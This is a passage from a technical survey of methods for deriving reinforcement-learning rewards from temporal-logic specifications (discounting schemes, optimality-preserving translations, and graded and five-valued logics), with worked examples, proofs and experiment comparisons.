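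Hahn and colleagues make the frequency of visits irrelevant by offering a single reward that every run with infinitely many accepting visits is certain to earn. They add a terminal state to the product. After each accepting transition, the agent moves to the terminal state with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the terminal state and no other reward.

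A run that would make k accepting transitions reaches the terminal state with probability 1 − ζᵏ. If k is infinite, the probability is 1, however much time passes between the transitions. Steady now has the value 1 and Risky has 0.9, which are their satisfaction probabilities.

The remaining source of error is a run that makes some accepting transitions and then fails. Suppose a policy visits the dock 20 times and then always gets stuck. Its satisfaction probability is 0, but with ζ = 0.9 it reaches the terminal state with probability 0.88. It would rank above a policy that satisfies the formula half the time. With ζ = 0.99, its value falls to 0.18 and it ranks below that policy.

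Hahn and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let a be a policy's satisfaction probability, p its probability of reaching the terminal state, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before its run settles into the states that it will repeat forever. Then

a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) f

Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best and second-best deterministic policies that depend only on the current product state. If (1 − ζ) f is less than δ for every such policy, the errors are too small to change which policy ranks first. A large enough ζ therefore always works, but how large depends on δ and f, which depend on the unknown transition probabilities. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, however, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right optimum, because any policy that might fail has a value below 1.

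Even where any ζ is good enough in theory, a low ζ can fail in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested Q-learning in an environment with two long chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions all the way but ends in a rejecting component, while the other has none along the way but ends in an accepting component. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning with a low ζ rated both chains as equally good because their values were too close to distinguish. It needed a ζ close to 1 to choose correctly. Across 21 small test environments, the largest with 122 states, the learned probabilities agreed with those from a model checker, a program with access to the full environment.

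A high ζ also delays the reward. With ζ = 0.99, the agent makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the terminal state. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that this requires long episodes and propose a shaped version equivalent to discounting some steps differently from others.

### Two discount factors

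Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent at every accepting state but keep the total for any run below or equal to 1. The rule is:

| Current product state | Reward | Discount on everything later |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

Suppose first that γ is equal to 1. A run with k accepting visits then has a return of

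(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_Bᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − γ_Bᵏ

which is the same expression as before, with γ_B in place of ζ. The agent no longer has to wait for one rare event, because it receives part of the reward at each visit.

Setting γ to exactly 1 causes a different problem. In a trap where the agent can only loop and earns nothing, the value v of the trap must satisfy v = 0 + γv. The only solution is 0 when γ is below 1, but every number is a solution when γ is 1, so Q-learning that starts with an estimate of 1 for the trap never lowers it. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, note that many earlier works allow γ = 1. They propose requiring a value of 0 for all states in components without accepting states, which leaves the expected return as the only solution.

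Bozkurt and colleagues instead keep γ below 1 but much closer to 1 than γ_B. They prove that as both approach 1, with (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tending to 0, the value of every policy tends to its satisfaction probability. Above some threshold, the optimal policy for the rewards is also optimal for the formula. The threshold depends on the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies, because the error in each value must be less than half that difference.

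The error also depends on how long the agent takes to return to an accepting state. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these numbers, Steady has a value of 0.999. A policy called Distant, which visits the dock once every 1,000 steps, is just as certain to satisfy G F *dock*, but its value is only 0.50, which is lower than Risky's.

The distances in the experiments were short enough for these settings. In a grid world with 20 cells, a robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without ever entering an unsafe one. Its moves went sideways one time in five. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy avoided the shortest route, which had a 20 percent risk of entering an unsafe cell, and took a longer route that succeeded with probability 1. In a second task, the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to notify an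 adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this task had 47 states and the product had 940. The robot again learned the intended routine.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues give a reward of 1 at every accepting state and discount only there. They call this eventual discounting because the time between accepting visits does not affect the return. Apart from a constant factor of 1 − γ, the return is again 1 − γᵏ for k accepting visits, so the objective agrees with that of Hahn and colleagues. It also shares the problem that traps can have several consistent values.

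The new element is a bound that holds for every γ instead of only above a threshold. Let O be the average number of accepting visits on runs that fail, for whichever policy makes this number largest. The satisfaction probability of the learned optimum is then at most

2 · log(1/γ) · O

below the best possible one. If O is 20, a shortfall of no more than 0.05 requires γ to be at least 0.99875. But the designer does not know O, which depends on the environment. O can even be infinite. If an accepting loop has an exit to a dead end, a policy that takes the exit with a tiny probability at each step makes a huge number of accepting visits before it fails, and a smaller probability makes the number larger still. The bound is therefore useful only for a restricted set of policies, such as deterministic ones that depend only on the current product state.

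The values of the four policies show how the rules differ. The numbers for eventual discounting include the factor 1 − γ.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | 1 per visit, γ = 0.99 | Terminal state with ζ = 0.99, or eventual discounting with γ = 0.99 | Two discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: every second step | 1 | 50.3 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Distant: every 1,000 steps | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 |
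| Risky: every step, or never | 0.9 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Doomed: 20 visits, then stuck | 0 | 18.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Voloshin and colleagues also address sparse rewards. They extend the idea behind CRM from reward machines to automata with guesses, so their learner works out what would have happened if the agent had jumped at a different moment. This improved learning in discrete and continuous environments.

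### Why no discounted reward fits every environment

Each of these rules has a parameter that the designer can set correctly only if they know the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues asked whether a better rule could work without this knowledge. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a procedure that takes the states, actions, initial state, labels and formula, and returns a reward specification. The procedure must set the rewards and the discount factor without access to the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the rewards must also be optimal for the formula.

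No such translation to discounted rewards exists, even for F *goal*. The proof uses an environment where the agent makes a single choice. The action "direct" leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The action "detour" leads to a waiting room, where the agent stays with probability r at each step and otherwise moves on to the goal.

Suppose a translation has fixed some rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ. The contradiction takes three steps.

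1. Let p = 1 and r = 1. "Direct" reaches the goal and "detour" leaves the agent in the waiting room forever. The direct run must therefore have a higher return than the waiting run. If V₁ and V₂ are the two returns, V₁ ≥ V₂ + ε for some ε > 0.
2. Choose a number of steps t so large that everything after step t adds at most ε/2 to any return. Then lower r very slightly below 1, so that the agent almost certainly stays in the waiting room for at least t steps. The rare runs that leave earlier add at most ε/8 to the expected return, so "detour" has a value of at most V₂ + 5ε/8.
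3. Lower p slightly below 1, so that "direct" loses at most ε/4 and keeps a value of at least V₂ + 3ε/4.

"Direct" is still optimal for the rewards, but it reaches the goal only with probability p, while "detour", like the policy Wait, now reaches it with probability 1. The optimal policy for the rewards is therefore not optimal for the formula.

The proof holds however the rewards depend on the run, so it also rules out reward machines and even rewards with unlimited memory. This is consistent with the thresholds in the results of Hahn and Bozkurt, which guarantee that some parameter works for each environment. An optimality-preserving translation would need a single parameter that works for all environments with the same states and actions.

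The theorem also applies when there are two discount factors. Alur and colleagues show that a designer can replace several discount factors with the largest one. In states with a smaller factor, the modified environment sends the agent to a final state that gives no reward, with the appropriate probability, and the other rewards grow slightly to compensate.

A translation may also change the environment in this way, with at most one real step for each step of the modified environment. No such translation of "always stay safe" into discounted rewards can guarantee that policies nearly optimal for the rewards are nearly optimal for the formula. A small change in the transition probabilities changes discounted values only a little, but it can make a perfectly safe policy certain to fail eventually.

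### Average rewards and the petrol station

Limit-average reward does not discount later rewards, so this proof does not apply to it. For F *goal*, a reward machine can give 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. The long-run average is 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

Alur and colleagues found an obstacle for G F *dock*. To rank "always at the dock" above "never at the dock", a finite machine that reads only the labels must give the first a higher average reward. But a robot that visits the dock rarely, for example once in a million steps, also satisfies the formula, and its average reward can be almost as low as that of a robot that never visits. A policy that stays at the dock with probability 0.999 and otherwise fails then has a higher average than one that is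 certain to keep returning once in a million steps, even though the second is more likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads the states and actions could succeed.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, proved that it can. They first show that the machine's memory is necessary. A car can either wait where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and it has to visit the station exactly once:

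¬*petrol* U (*petrol* ∧ X G ¬*petrol*)

Every successful run visits the station once and then waits forever, so it has the same long-run average reward as a run in which the car waits from the start and never visits the station. No Markov reward can distinguish the two, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A reward machine that counts the visits as "none", "one" or "more" solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is "one".

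For the general case, Le and colleagues give a reward of 1 per step inside accepting end components in which each state has exactly one permitted action. The restriction to one action is needed because an accepting component can contain a smaller loop that is not accepting. Without it, a robot in a corridor that includes the dock could stand still at the far end forever and collect the full reward. An agent that keeps to the permitted actions visits every state of the component infinitely often, including the accepting ones. If it deviates, the rewards stop. Steady and Distant both earn 1 at every step once they are on their rounds, however long the round is.

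Finding these components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. To remove this requirement, the machine records every transition seen so far in the run and recomputes the components from this record. The record may at first be incomplete, so a loop that looks closed may have an exit. But if the agent repeats an action forever, every possible outcome eventually occurs with probability 1. A run can therefore earn a long-run average reward of 1 only if its loop really is closed and accepting. If a new transition appears after the rewards have stopped, the agent can earn rewards again.

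The result is an optimality-preserving translation for every omega-regular objective. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. However, the machine needs a separate state for every set of transitions that the agent may have seen, so its number of states is exponential in the size of the product. If the possible transitions are known in advance, a machine about as large as the Rabin automaton is enough.

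The theorem also qualifies a statement in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) that LDBAs are strictly more expressive than reward machines because LDBAs cover infinite runs. The waiting-room proof supports this for discounted reward machines. But with average rewards and access to the states and actions, reward machines are enough to find the optimal policy for any objective an LDBA can express.

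### Learning in the limit

An exact translation is useful only if the agent can learn from average rewards. Existing algorithms had been proven to converge only in environments with a convenient structure, such as those where the agent can always return to any earlier state. The product of the environment and a reward machine rarely has this structure. For example, if the machine counts a car's visits to the petrol station, the count can never go from two back to one.

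Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems instead. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a permitted failure probability of 1/k², and any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards can do the learning. If a policy's average reward is c below the best, its discounted return in round k falls short by roughly ck. For large k, this shortfall far exceeds the tolerance, so the learner must eventually reject every such policy. As in the method of Palasamudram and colleagues, only finitely many rounds fail, with probability 1. From some round on, every policy the algorithm returns is therefore optimal for the average reward, and so for the formula.

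This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues, because Le and colleagues do not limit the number of samples in advance. They prove only that a last bad round exists, and its timing depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* treats the rule of Bozkurt and colleagues, with both discount factors fixed below 1, as a separate "LTL-in-the-limit" objective. Like other discounted objectives, it allows PAC guarantees. But these guarantees apply to the discounted objective, and nobody can say how far its optimum is from the formula's without knowing more about the environment. The designer can have either a guarantee for an approximation of unknown quality or convergence to the exact objective at an unknown time.

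### One policy for many formulas

All these constructions train a policy for a single formula, so each new formula requires new training. DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, ICLR 2025) instead trains one policy that can follow formulas that were not used in training. It translates a new formula into an LDBA and searches the automaton for paths to accepting cycles. Each path gives a sequence of instructions about which labels to reach next and which to avoid on the way. The policy is a neural network that takes such a sequence as an input, so it only has to learn to follow sequences.

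This works for both endless and finite tasks, because the agent can repeat the instructions from an accepting cycle forever. In experiments in discrete and continuous environments, DeepLTL satisfied new formulas more often and in fewer steps than earlier methods for following many formulas. The evidence is empirical, and the theorems about optimal policies for a single formula do not extend to a network that must generalize to new ones.

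## Truth values between 0 and 1

Every reward described so far comes from formulas that are true or false of a run. Researchers have also changed the logic so that a formula has a value between 0 and 1 and a run can partly satisfy it.

### Functions in place of "and", "or" and "not"

Almagor and colleagues call their logic LTL[F]. The F in brackets stands for a set of functions that the designer chooses, and is unrelated to the operator F for "eventually". Each function takes one or more numbers between 0 and 1 and returns another. These functions replace the Boolean connectives, while the temporal operators take the best or worst value over time.

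| Formula | Value at position i of a run |
|---|---|
| atom p | 1 if p is in the label at i, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| X φ | the value of φ at i + 1 |
| F φ | the largest value of φ at any position from i on |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ at any position from i on |
| φ U ψ | the largest value, over all j ≥ i, of min(ψ at j, φ at every position from i to j − 1) |
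| ∇λ φ | λ times the value of φ |
| φ ⊕λ ψ | λ times the value of φ plus 1 − λ times the value of ψ |

With only the values 0 and 1 and without the last two rows, this is ordinary LTL. The weighting operator ∇ and the averaging operator ⊕ create the values in between. For example, a designer may want a server to grant each request at once and to keep the grant for a second step:

G(*request* → (*grant* ⊕¾ X *grant*))

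The value is 1 if every request gets a grant that arrives on time and lasts two steps. It is ¾ if some grants last only one step, and ¼ if some arrive one step late. A request that gets no grant in either step lowers the value to 0.

Weights can also lower the score of a server that satisfies its specification only because nobody sends it a request. To do this, Almagor and colleagues add the clause ¬(∇¾ G ¬*request*). If no request ever arrives, G ¬*request* has the value 1, so the clause has the value 1 − ¾ = ¼, and the conjunction can't exceed ¼. If at least one request arrives, the clause has the value 1 and doesn't affect the conjunction's value.

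A related operator maps x to λx + (1 − λ), which limits how much violating a minor requirement can lower the value. In one example, a vending machine should always have coins for change. With λ = ⅛, running out of coins lowers the value only to ⅞.

The logic also works on finite runs. The maximum and minimum then stop at the last position, where X φ has the value 0. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, used this version to compute strategies against an unpredictable environment. One of their motivating examples is a home robot that should cook dinner, wash the dishes and do the laundry before its battery dies, with dinner the most important and the dishes next. A suitable formula is

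F *dinner* ⊕0.6 (F *dishes* ⊕0.75 F *laundry*)

Dinner is worth 0.6, the dishes 0.3 and the laundry 0.1, so dinner alone beats the other two chores together.

### Only finitely many values

If the atoms are true or false, an LTL[F] formula φ of size |φ| can take at most 2^|φ| different values. Almagor and colleagues prove this by induction. An atom has two values. A function of several subformulas has at most one value for each combination of their values, so the bounds for the subformulas multiply. The temporal operators create no new values, because they only take maxima and minima of values the subformulas already have.

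The number of possible values can grow exponentially with the number of atoms. In p₁ ⊕½ (p₂ ⊕½ (p₃ ⊕½ …)), the first atom has weight ½, the second ¼ and so on, like the digits of a binary fraction, so a formula with n atoms can take at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ values.

A second theorem shows that for every LTL[F] formula φ and every set of values, some ordinary LTL formula is true of exactly the runs on which φ has a value in that set. For example, φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") has a value of at least c exactly when ψ is at least c at some position and φ is at least c at all earlier positions, which is an ordinary "until" between two yes-or-no statements. An LTL[F] formula with Boolean atoms therefore sorts runs into finitely many groups, each of which an automaton can already recognise, and gives each group a number.

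This is enough to rank the three conveyor belts, which no single LTL formula can do. The formula A ∨ ∇½ B has the value 1 for "always A", ½ for "always B" and 0 for "always C". Its expected value under any policy is

½ · P(the first action is A) + ½ · P(the first action is A or B)

The same decomposition works for every LTL[F] formula with Boolean atoms. If its possible values in increasing order are v₀, v₁, …, vₘ, the expected value is

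v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) · P(value ≥ v₁) + … + (vₘ − vₘ₋₁) · P(value ≥ vₘ)

and each of these events is an LTL formula. Maximizing the expected value thus amounts to the earlier remedy of giving points for several LTL formulas. LTL[F] still can't separate all possible arrival times or express "p at every even step". Nor does it escape the impossibility theorem for learning, since F *goal* is itself an LTL[F] formula.

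The main advantage of LTL[F] over LTL is that its formulas can be shorter. Almagor and colleagues show that the equivalent LTL formula can be longer by more than any polynomial factor. Checking a system against an LTL[F] formula is still in the same complexity class as checking it against an LTL formula, provided the functions it uses are not too hard to compute.

### Grading the atoms

To use distances, the designer must also grade the atoms, so that the labelling function gives each atom a degree between 0 and 1 in each state. Almagor and colleagues allow this. The number of values remains finite in a finite environment but can be infinite in a continuous one.

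For the warehouse task, let *safe* be an atom whose degree rises with the distance from the hazard, and *goal* one whose degree rises as the robot approaches the goal region. The formula G *safe* ∧ F *goal* takes the lowest safety degree and the highest goal degree of the run, and then the smaller of the two. Suppose the designer's scales give the four runs the degrees in the second and third columns:

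| Run | G *safe* | F *goal* | True or false | Minimum | Product | max(0, x + y − 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | true | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | true | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | false | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | false | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.15 |

Unlike the true-or-false formula, the minimum separates A from B and C from D. But it ranks C, which never reaches the goal, above B, which completes the task. A designer who considers the hazard very dangerous may want this order, but here it results only from how values on the two scales happen to compare.

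Tabuada and Neider point out that logicians have several common definitions of "and" for degrees of truth, including the product and max(0, x + y − 1), and that Almagor and colleagues do not examine whether the minimum is the best definition for measuring quality. In this example, neither alternative puts B ahead, and neither does an equally weighted average.

Calibrating the atoms so that each one's degree is above ½ whenever the ordinary atom is true and below ½ whenever it is false solves the problem. The same then holds for every formula built with the minimum, the maximum, 1 − x and the temporal operators. The safety degrees already meet this condition, because B stays outside the hazard and D does not. The goal degrees do not, because C has degree 0.7 outside the goal region. Halving the degree everywhere outside the region gives C 0.35 and D 0.05, and the values of the four runs become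 1.0, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Signed robustness builds a similar boundary, at zero, into the logic.

Calibrated values rank individual runs correctly, but their averages may rank policies incorrectly. A policy that misses the goal in every run with a value of 0.45 has a higher average than one that succeeds with a value of 1 in 40 percent of runs and scores 0 in the rest, which averages 0.40.

An improvement can also leave the minimum unchanged. In run B, the value is 0.6 whether the goal degree is 0.6 or 1.0. Once the robot has spent one step at safety degree 0.2, staying there forever does not lower the value of G *safe* further, because that value depends only on the worst step.

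### Five truth values and a better implication

Robust LTL, the five-valued logic of Tabuada and Neider, needs no numbers from the designer. The atoms remain true or false. The value of G p records the answers to four ordinary LTL questions, whether G p, F G p, G F p and F p are true. Each answer implies the next, so only five combinations are possible:

| Value of G p | What happens to p |
|---|---|
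| 1111 | always true |
| 0111 | false at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | true infinitely often and false infinitely often |
| 0001 | true at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | never true |

Only 1111 counts as true, and the other four values are increasingly serious kinds of falsehood. A robot that enters the hazard once now scores higher than one that stays there. "And" and "or" are again the minimum and maximum, but implication is new. The value of φ → ψ is 1111 if the value of ψ is at least that of φ, and otherwise it is the value of ψ.

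This repairs the specification G *clear* → G ¬*hazard*, which in LTL lets the robot do anything once a worker steps into the aisle. If the worker is there only at step 7, the assumption has the value 0111. The implication is fully true only if the guarantee has a value of at least 0111, so the robot may enter the hazard a finite number of times but must eventually stay out permanently. If it drives into the hazard at step 20 and remains there, the implication has the value 0001.

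LTL[F] defines φ → ψ as max(1 − φ, ψ), so the implication still has the value 1 if *clear* is false at even one step.

A robot with a horn that attracts workers can still exploit robust LTL, but with more effort. If it sounds the horn only once, the implication is true only if the robot enters the hazard finitely many times. To stay in the hazard from the start and still make the implication true, the robot has to keep the aisle occupied at every step.

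For G(*request* → F *grant*), the weaker values correspond to familiar forms of fairness. The value is at least 0111 if infinitely many requests lead to infinitely many grants, and at least 0011 if requests at every step from some point on lead to infinitely many grants.

Tabuada and Neider prove that robust LTL and LTL are equally expressive, so automata can already make these distinctions too. For a formula with k subformulas, the automaton grows in proportion to k · 5ᵏ instead of k · 2ᵏ. They study checking systems and constructing controllers, not learning. The five truth values are only ordered, so a designer would have to assign them numbers to use the logic for rewards. On finite runs, F G p and G F p mean the same thing, so the value 0011 would disappear.

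### Registers with running minima and maxima

Adalat and Belardinelli turn graded formulas on finite runs into rewards using a quantitative reward monitor, a finite-state machine with registers (memory cells that each hold a number). Their formulas combine graded atoms through the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x, and contain no weights or averages. The designer writes a list of formulas, each with a weight ρ, and the monitor for each formula emits ρ times the number in its reward register.

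A program builds the monitor from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | What its register holds |
|---|---|
| atom p | the degree of p |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the register of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two registers |
| X φ | the value read from the state after the action |
| F φ | the largest value of φ so far |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ so far |
| F G φ or G F φ | the latest value of φ |
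| φ U ψ | the largest value so far of min(smallest φ so far, largest ψ so far) |

For G *safe* ∧ F *goal*, suppose the safety degrees in three successive steps are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0 and the goal degrees are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The running minimum of safety is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and the running maximum of goal is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The reward register holds the smaller of the two at each step, which is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent therefore gets feedback at every step, whereas a Boolean monitor would give none until the robot reached the goal.

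A violated safety formula also overrides the others. For the rest of the episode, the combined monitor emits a fixed reward of zero or less. Whether this happens depends on the scale too. In the table of four runs, run D has a safety degree of 0.2 inside the hazard, so it would not trigger an override that applies only at degree 0.

The number of states and transitions in the monitor grows only linearly with the size of the formula, whereas the automaton for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in size. The growth is linear because each part of the monitor is a short chain of states ending in a loop, and all the chains advance together, so combining them adds few new states. But each state has a single successor that doesn't depend on the labels, so the history of the run is stored in the registers, which the theorem's bound excludes. Even with Boolean atoms, n registers can hold up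 to 2ⁿ combinations of values.

The rule for "until" is wrong as published, although the paper includes a correctness proof. The rule already fails on the earlier shelf-and-dock formula:

¬*shelf* U (*shelf* ∧ F *dock*)

A run that crosses open floor, reaches the shelf, crosses the floor again and reaches the dock satisfies the formula, so the formula's value is 1. In the monitor, the smallest value of ¬*shelf* drops to 0 at the step when the robot reaches the shelf, and remains 0 afterwards. Before that step, *shelf* ∧ F *dock* is 0. The minimum of the two registers is therefore 0 at every step, and with Boolean atoms the monitor never emits a reward for any run.

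Three registers that respect the order of events give the right value. They start at n = 1, c = 0 and r = 0, and the monitor updates them in this order at each step:

1. c ← max(c, min(*shelf*, n))
2. r ← max(r, min(c, *dock*))
3. n ← min(n, 1 − *shelf*)

Here n is the degree to which the robot has stayed away from the shelf on earlier steps, c is the degree to which it has completed the first stage, and r is the value of the whole formula. On the example run, c becomes 1 at the shelf and r becomes 1 at the dock. Visiting the dock before the shelf correctly leaves r at 0.

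### What the agent observes and when it is paid

Adalat and Belardinelli define a product in which the agent's state consists of the environment state and the monitor state. This state omits the registers, although the reward depends on what they store, such as how close the robot came to the hazard earlier. Donnelly and colleagues found much the same fault in RMLGym.

It also undermines the paper's theorem that a policy depending only on the product state is good enough. Suppose a robot at a hub has to visit both a left and a right room, F *left* ∧ F *right*, and each trip takes two steps. When the robot returns from its first visit, the monitor's two-state loop has returned to its initial state, so the product state is the same as at the start. A deterministic policy therefore chooses the same room again and never finishes, while a random one finishes eventually but makes unnecessary trips.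 If the state included the registers, the policy could choose the unvisited room. The registers are easy to add when the learner is a neural network, which can take their values as extra inputs, but a table of estimates would need a separate row for every combination of values.

The second problem is that the definition gives the full value of the reward register as the reward at every step. For example, with F *goal* over 100 steps, a robot that immediately reaches a degree of 0.7 and makes no further progress collects 70. A robot that remains at 0.2 for 60 steps and then completes the task collects 0.2 × 60 + 1.0 × 40 = 52. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 44 and 27. Rewarding every step encourages early success when the monitor is Boolean, but with a graded monitor it can give an early near miss a higher return than a later success.

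The distortion is worse if success ends the episode. In Acrobot, the arm-swinging task, F *reach_goal* has a weight of 50. Once the arm has reached a degree of 0.9, it receives 45 points for this formula at every later step, even if it falls back, because the running maximum stays at 0.9. Reaching the full height earns 50 points once and ends the episode, so the arm receives no further reward. Other terms and a time penalty of 1 per step do not remove the incentive to stay just short of the goal.

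Setting the reward equal to the change in the register would avoid this. Over an undiscounted episode, the rewards add up to the register's final value minus its initial value, so the robots in the first example would receive totals of 0.7 and 1.0. A robot would still get feedback as soon as it made progress.

### The experiments

Adalat and Belardinelli's comparison of Boolean monitors with hand-written rewards also included quantitative monitors and covered 12 environments. In six small grid worlds, the agents used tabular Q-learning, in 500 runs of 2,000 episodes. In the other six, which have continuous states, they used PPO, a common algorithm for training neural-network policies, in 10 runs of 500,000 steps (a million for Pendulum). The figures show task completion at the end of an episode, in percent, averaged over all of training.

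| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Quantitative | Other differences between the two monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 | quantitative adds a reward for speed and a larger weight on the goal |
| Pendulum | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 | Boolean atoms require exact values |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.78 | 7.43 | 14.43 | none in the formulas |
| Cart-Pole | 44.67 | 30.92 | 33.34 | none in the formulas |
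| Mountain Car | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 | quantitative adds a reward for speed |
| Lunar Lander | 57.45 | 43.44 | 45.61 | different formulas |
| Taxi | 71.19 | 46.50 | 52.76 | different formulas |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96 | 27.10 | 28.70 | different formulas |
| Sokoban | 50.23 | 52.00 | 53.15 | different formulas |
| Cliff Walking | 85.33 | 84.38 | 84.95 | none, and both use Boolean atoms |
| Island Navigation | 96.81 | 76.37 | 76.72 | none, and both use Boolean atoms |
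| Frozen Lake | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 | none, and both use Boolean atoms |

The quantitative monitor had a higher average than the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments. The exception was Frozen Lake, where the Boolean monitor was ahead by 3.2 points, with reported margins of error of only 0.1, although the abstract says that quantitative monitors "consistently subsume" Boolean ones. Both monitors used the same atoms and formulas there, so graded truth can't explain the gap. They also shared atoms and formulas in Cliff Walking and Island Navigation, where they were within 0.6 points of each other. The quantitative monitor clearly beat the hand-written reward in two environments, Mountain Car and Sokoban, and was level with it in Frozen Lake.

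The paper kept Boolean atoms in several grid worlds because distance was a poor guide there, drawing the agent towards areas near the goal but full of obstacles. It acknowledges that the advantage of a quantitative monitor depends entirely on how good a measure of progress the designer can find.

The largest gains cannot be attributed to grading alone. In Acrobot, the quantitative monitor also rewarded upward speed, which helps the arm build up its swing. In Pendulum, the Boolean atom *upright* was true only if the cosine of the angle was exactly 1, and *stabilised* only if the angular velocity was exactly 1, so the Boolean agent could hardly ever earn a reward for either. A Boolean baseline with a tolerance of a few degrees would have been fairer.

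The Mountain Car scores don't clearly show that any method succeeded. Completion rises linearly from 0 at position −1.2 to 1 at the flag, at position 0.5. A car resting at the bottom of the valley, near −0.5, therefore scores about 40 percent, roughly the average of all three methods.

In the remaining two environments, Cart-Pole and Bipedal Walker, the monitors had the same formulas and weights and differed only in their atoms. The quantitative monitor gained 2.4 points in Cart-Pole and 7.0 in Bipedal Walker. Even these comparisons favour it somewhat, because the completion measure averages the same graded atoms that the quantitative agent trained on. The Boolean atoms in Bipedal Walker were also strict, requiring a degree of at least 0.99.

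None of the 12 specifications uses "until" or requires events in a particular order, so the faulty rule did not affect the results. But this means the experiments do not test the monitors on ordered tasks, such as going to the shelf and then the dock.

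## Truth that loses value with delay

An LTL[F] formula with true-or-false atoms can take only finitely many values, so it cannot give every possible arrival time its own score. Two related logics can, because their temporal operators give less weight to later events. Eventual discounting, by contrast, discounts the rewards but leaves the formula true or false.

### Operators that expire at random

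*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) introduced geometric LTL (GLTL), in which every temporal operator has a random time limit. At each step the operator expires with probability 1 − λ, so with λ = 0.99 it lasts about 100 steps on average. F p is false if it expires before p has held, and G p is true if it expires before p has failed.

The chance of surviving n steps is λⁿ. A run on which p first holds at step n therefore satisfies F p with probability λⁿ, and one on which p first fails at step n satisfies G p with probability 1 − λⁿ.

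Littman and colleagues motivate the logic with an example in which ordinary rewards can lead an agent to the wrong choice. The task is to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. One action takes the agent through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. The other traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise leads to the goal without entering a bad state. The second action is better for every p below 1, because the first never succeeds.

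Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 at the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The second action then has the higher return only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

For p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 is enough. For p = 0.3, the bracket is negative, so no penalty works, and a heavier penalty makes the second action look even worse. The discounted sum counts every step in a bad state, while the task depends only on whether any such step occurs.

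The GLTL formula ¬*bad* U *goal* ranks the two actions correctly for every p below 1 because its state records whether the agent has already been in a bad state. A reward machine with the same memory would also work, so this example shows the value of memory rather than of random expiry, which mainly helps by making learning easier.

To find a policy, software turns the formula into a "specification MDP", which tracks progress through the formula and has random transitions for the expiry of operators. Combining it with the environment gives an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for acceptance. In one test on a grid of 25 cells, a robot had to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then go to a green cell:

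(¬*blue* U *red*) ∧ F(*red* ∧ F *green*)

The combined MDP had 98 states. In a layout with a partial blue wall between red and green, the optimal policy went around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to reach green, because the ban on blue ends once the agent reaches red. The researchers computed these policies by planning with known transition probabilities, so the tests provide no evidence about learning.

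### A race between two clocks

Alur and colleagues, in their paper on discounted LTL, object that GLTL has no clear meaning when operators are nested. In LTL, G F *dock* requires F *dock* to be true separately at every position. The specification MDP instead runs one attempt at a time, waiting for a visit to the dock and starting again after each one. If the inner "eventually" expires during the wait, the run fails, but if the outer "always" expires first, the run succeeds.

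Take a robot that never visits its dock, and let both operators survive each step with probability λ. Following the construction, the probability V of success satisfies

V = λ((1 − λ) + λV), so V = λ/(1 + λ)

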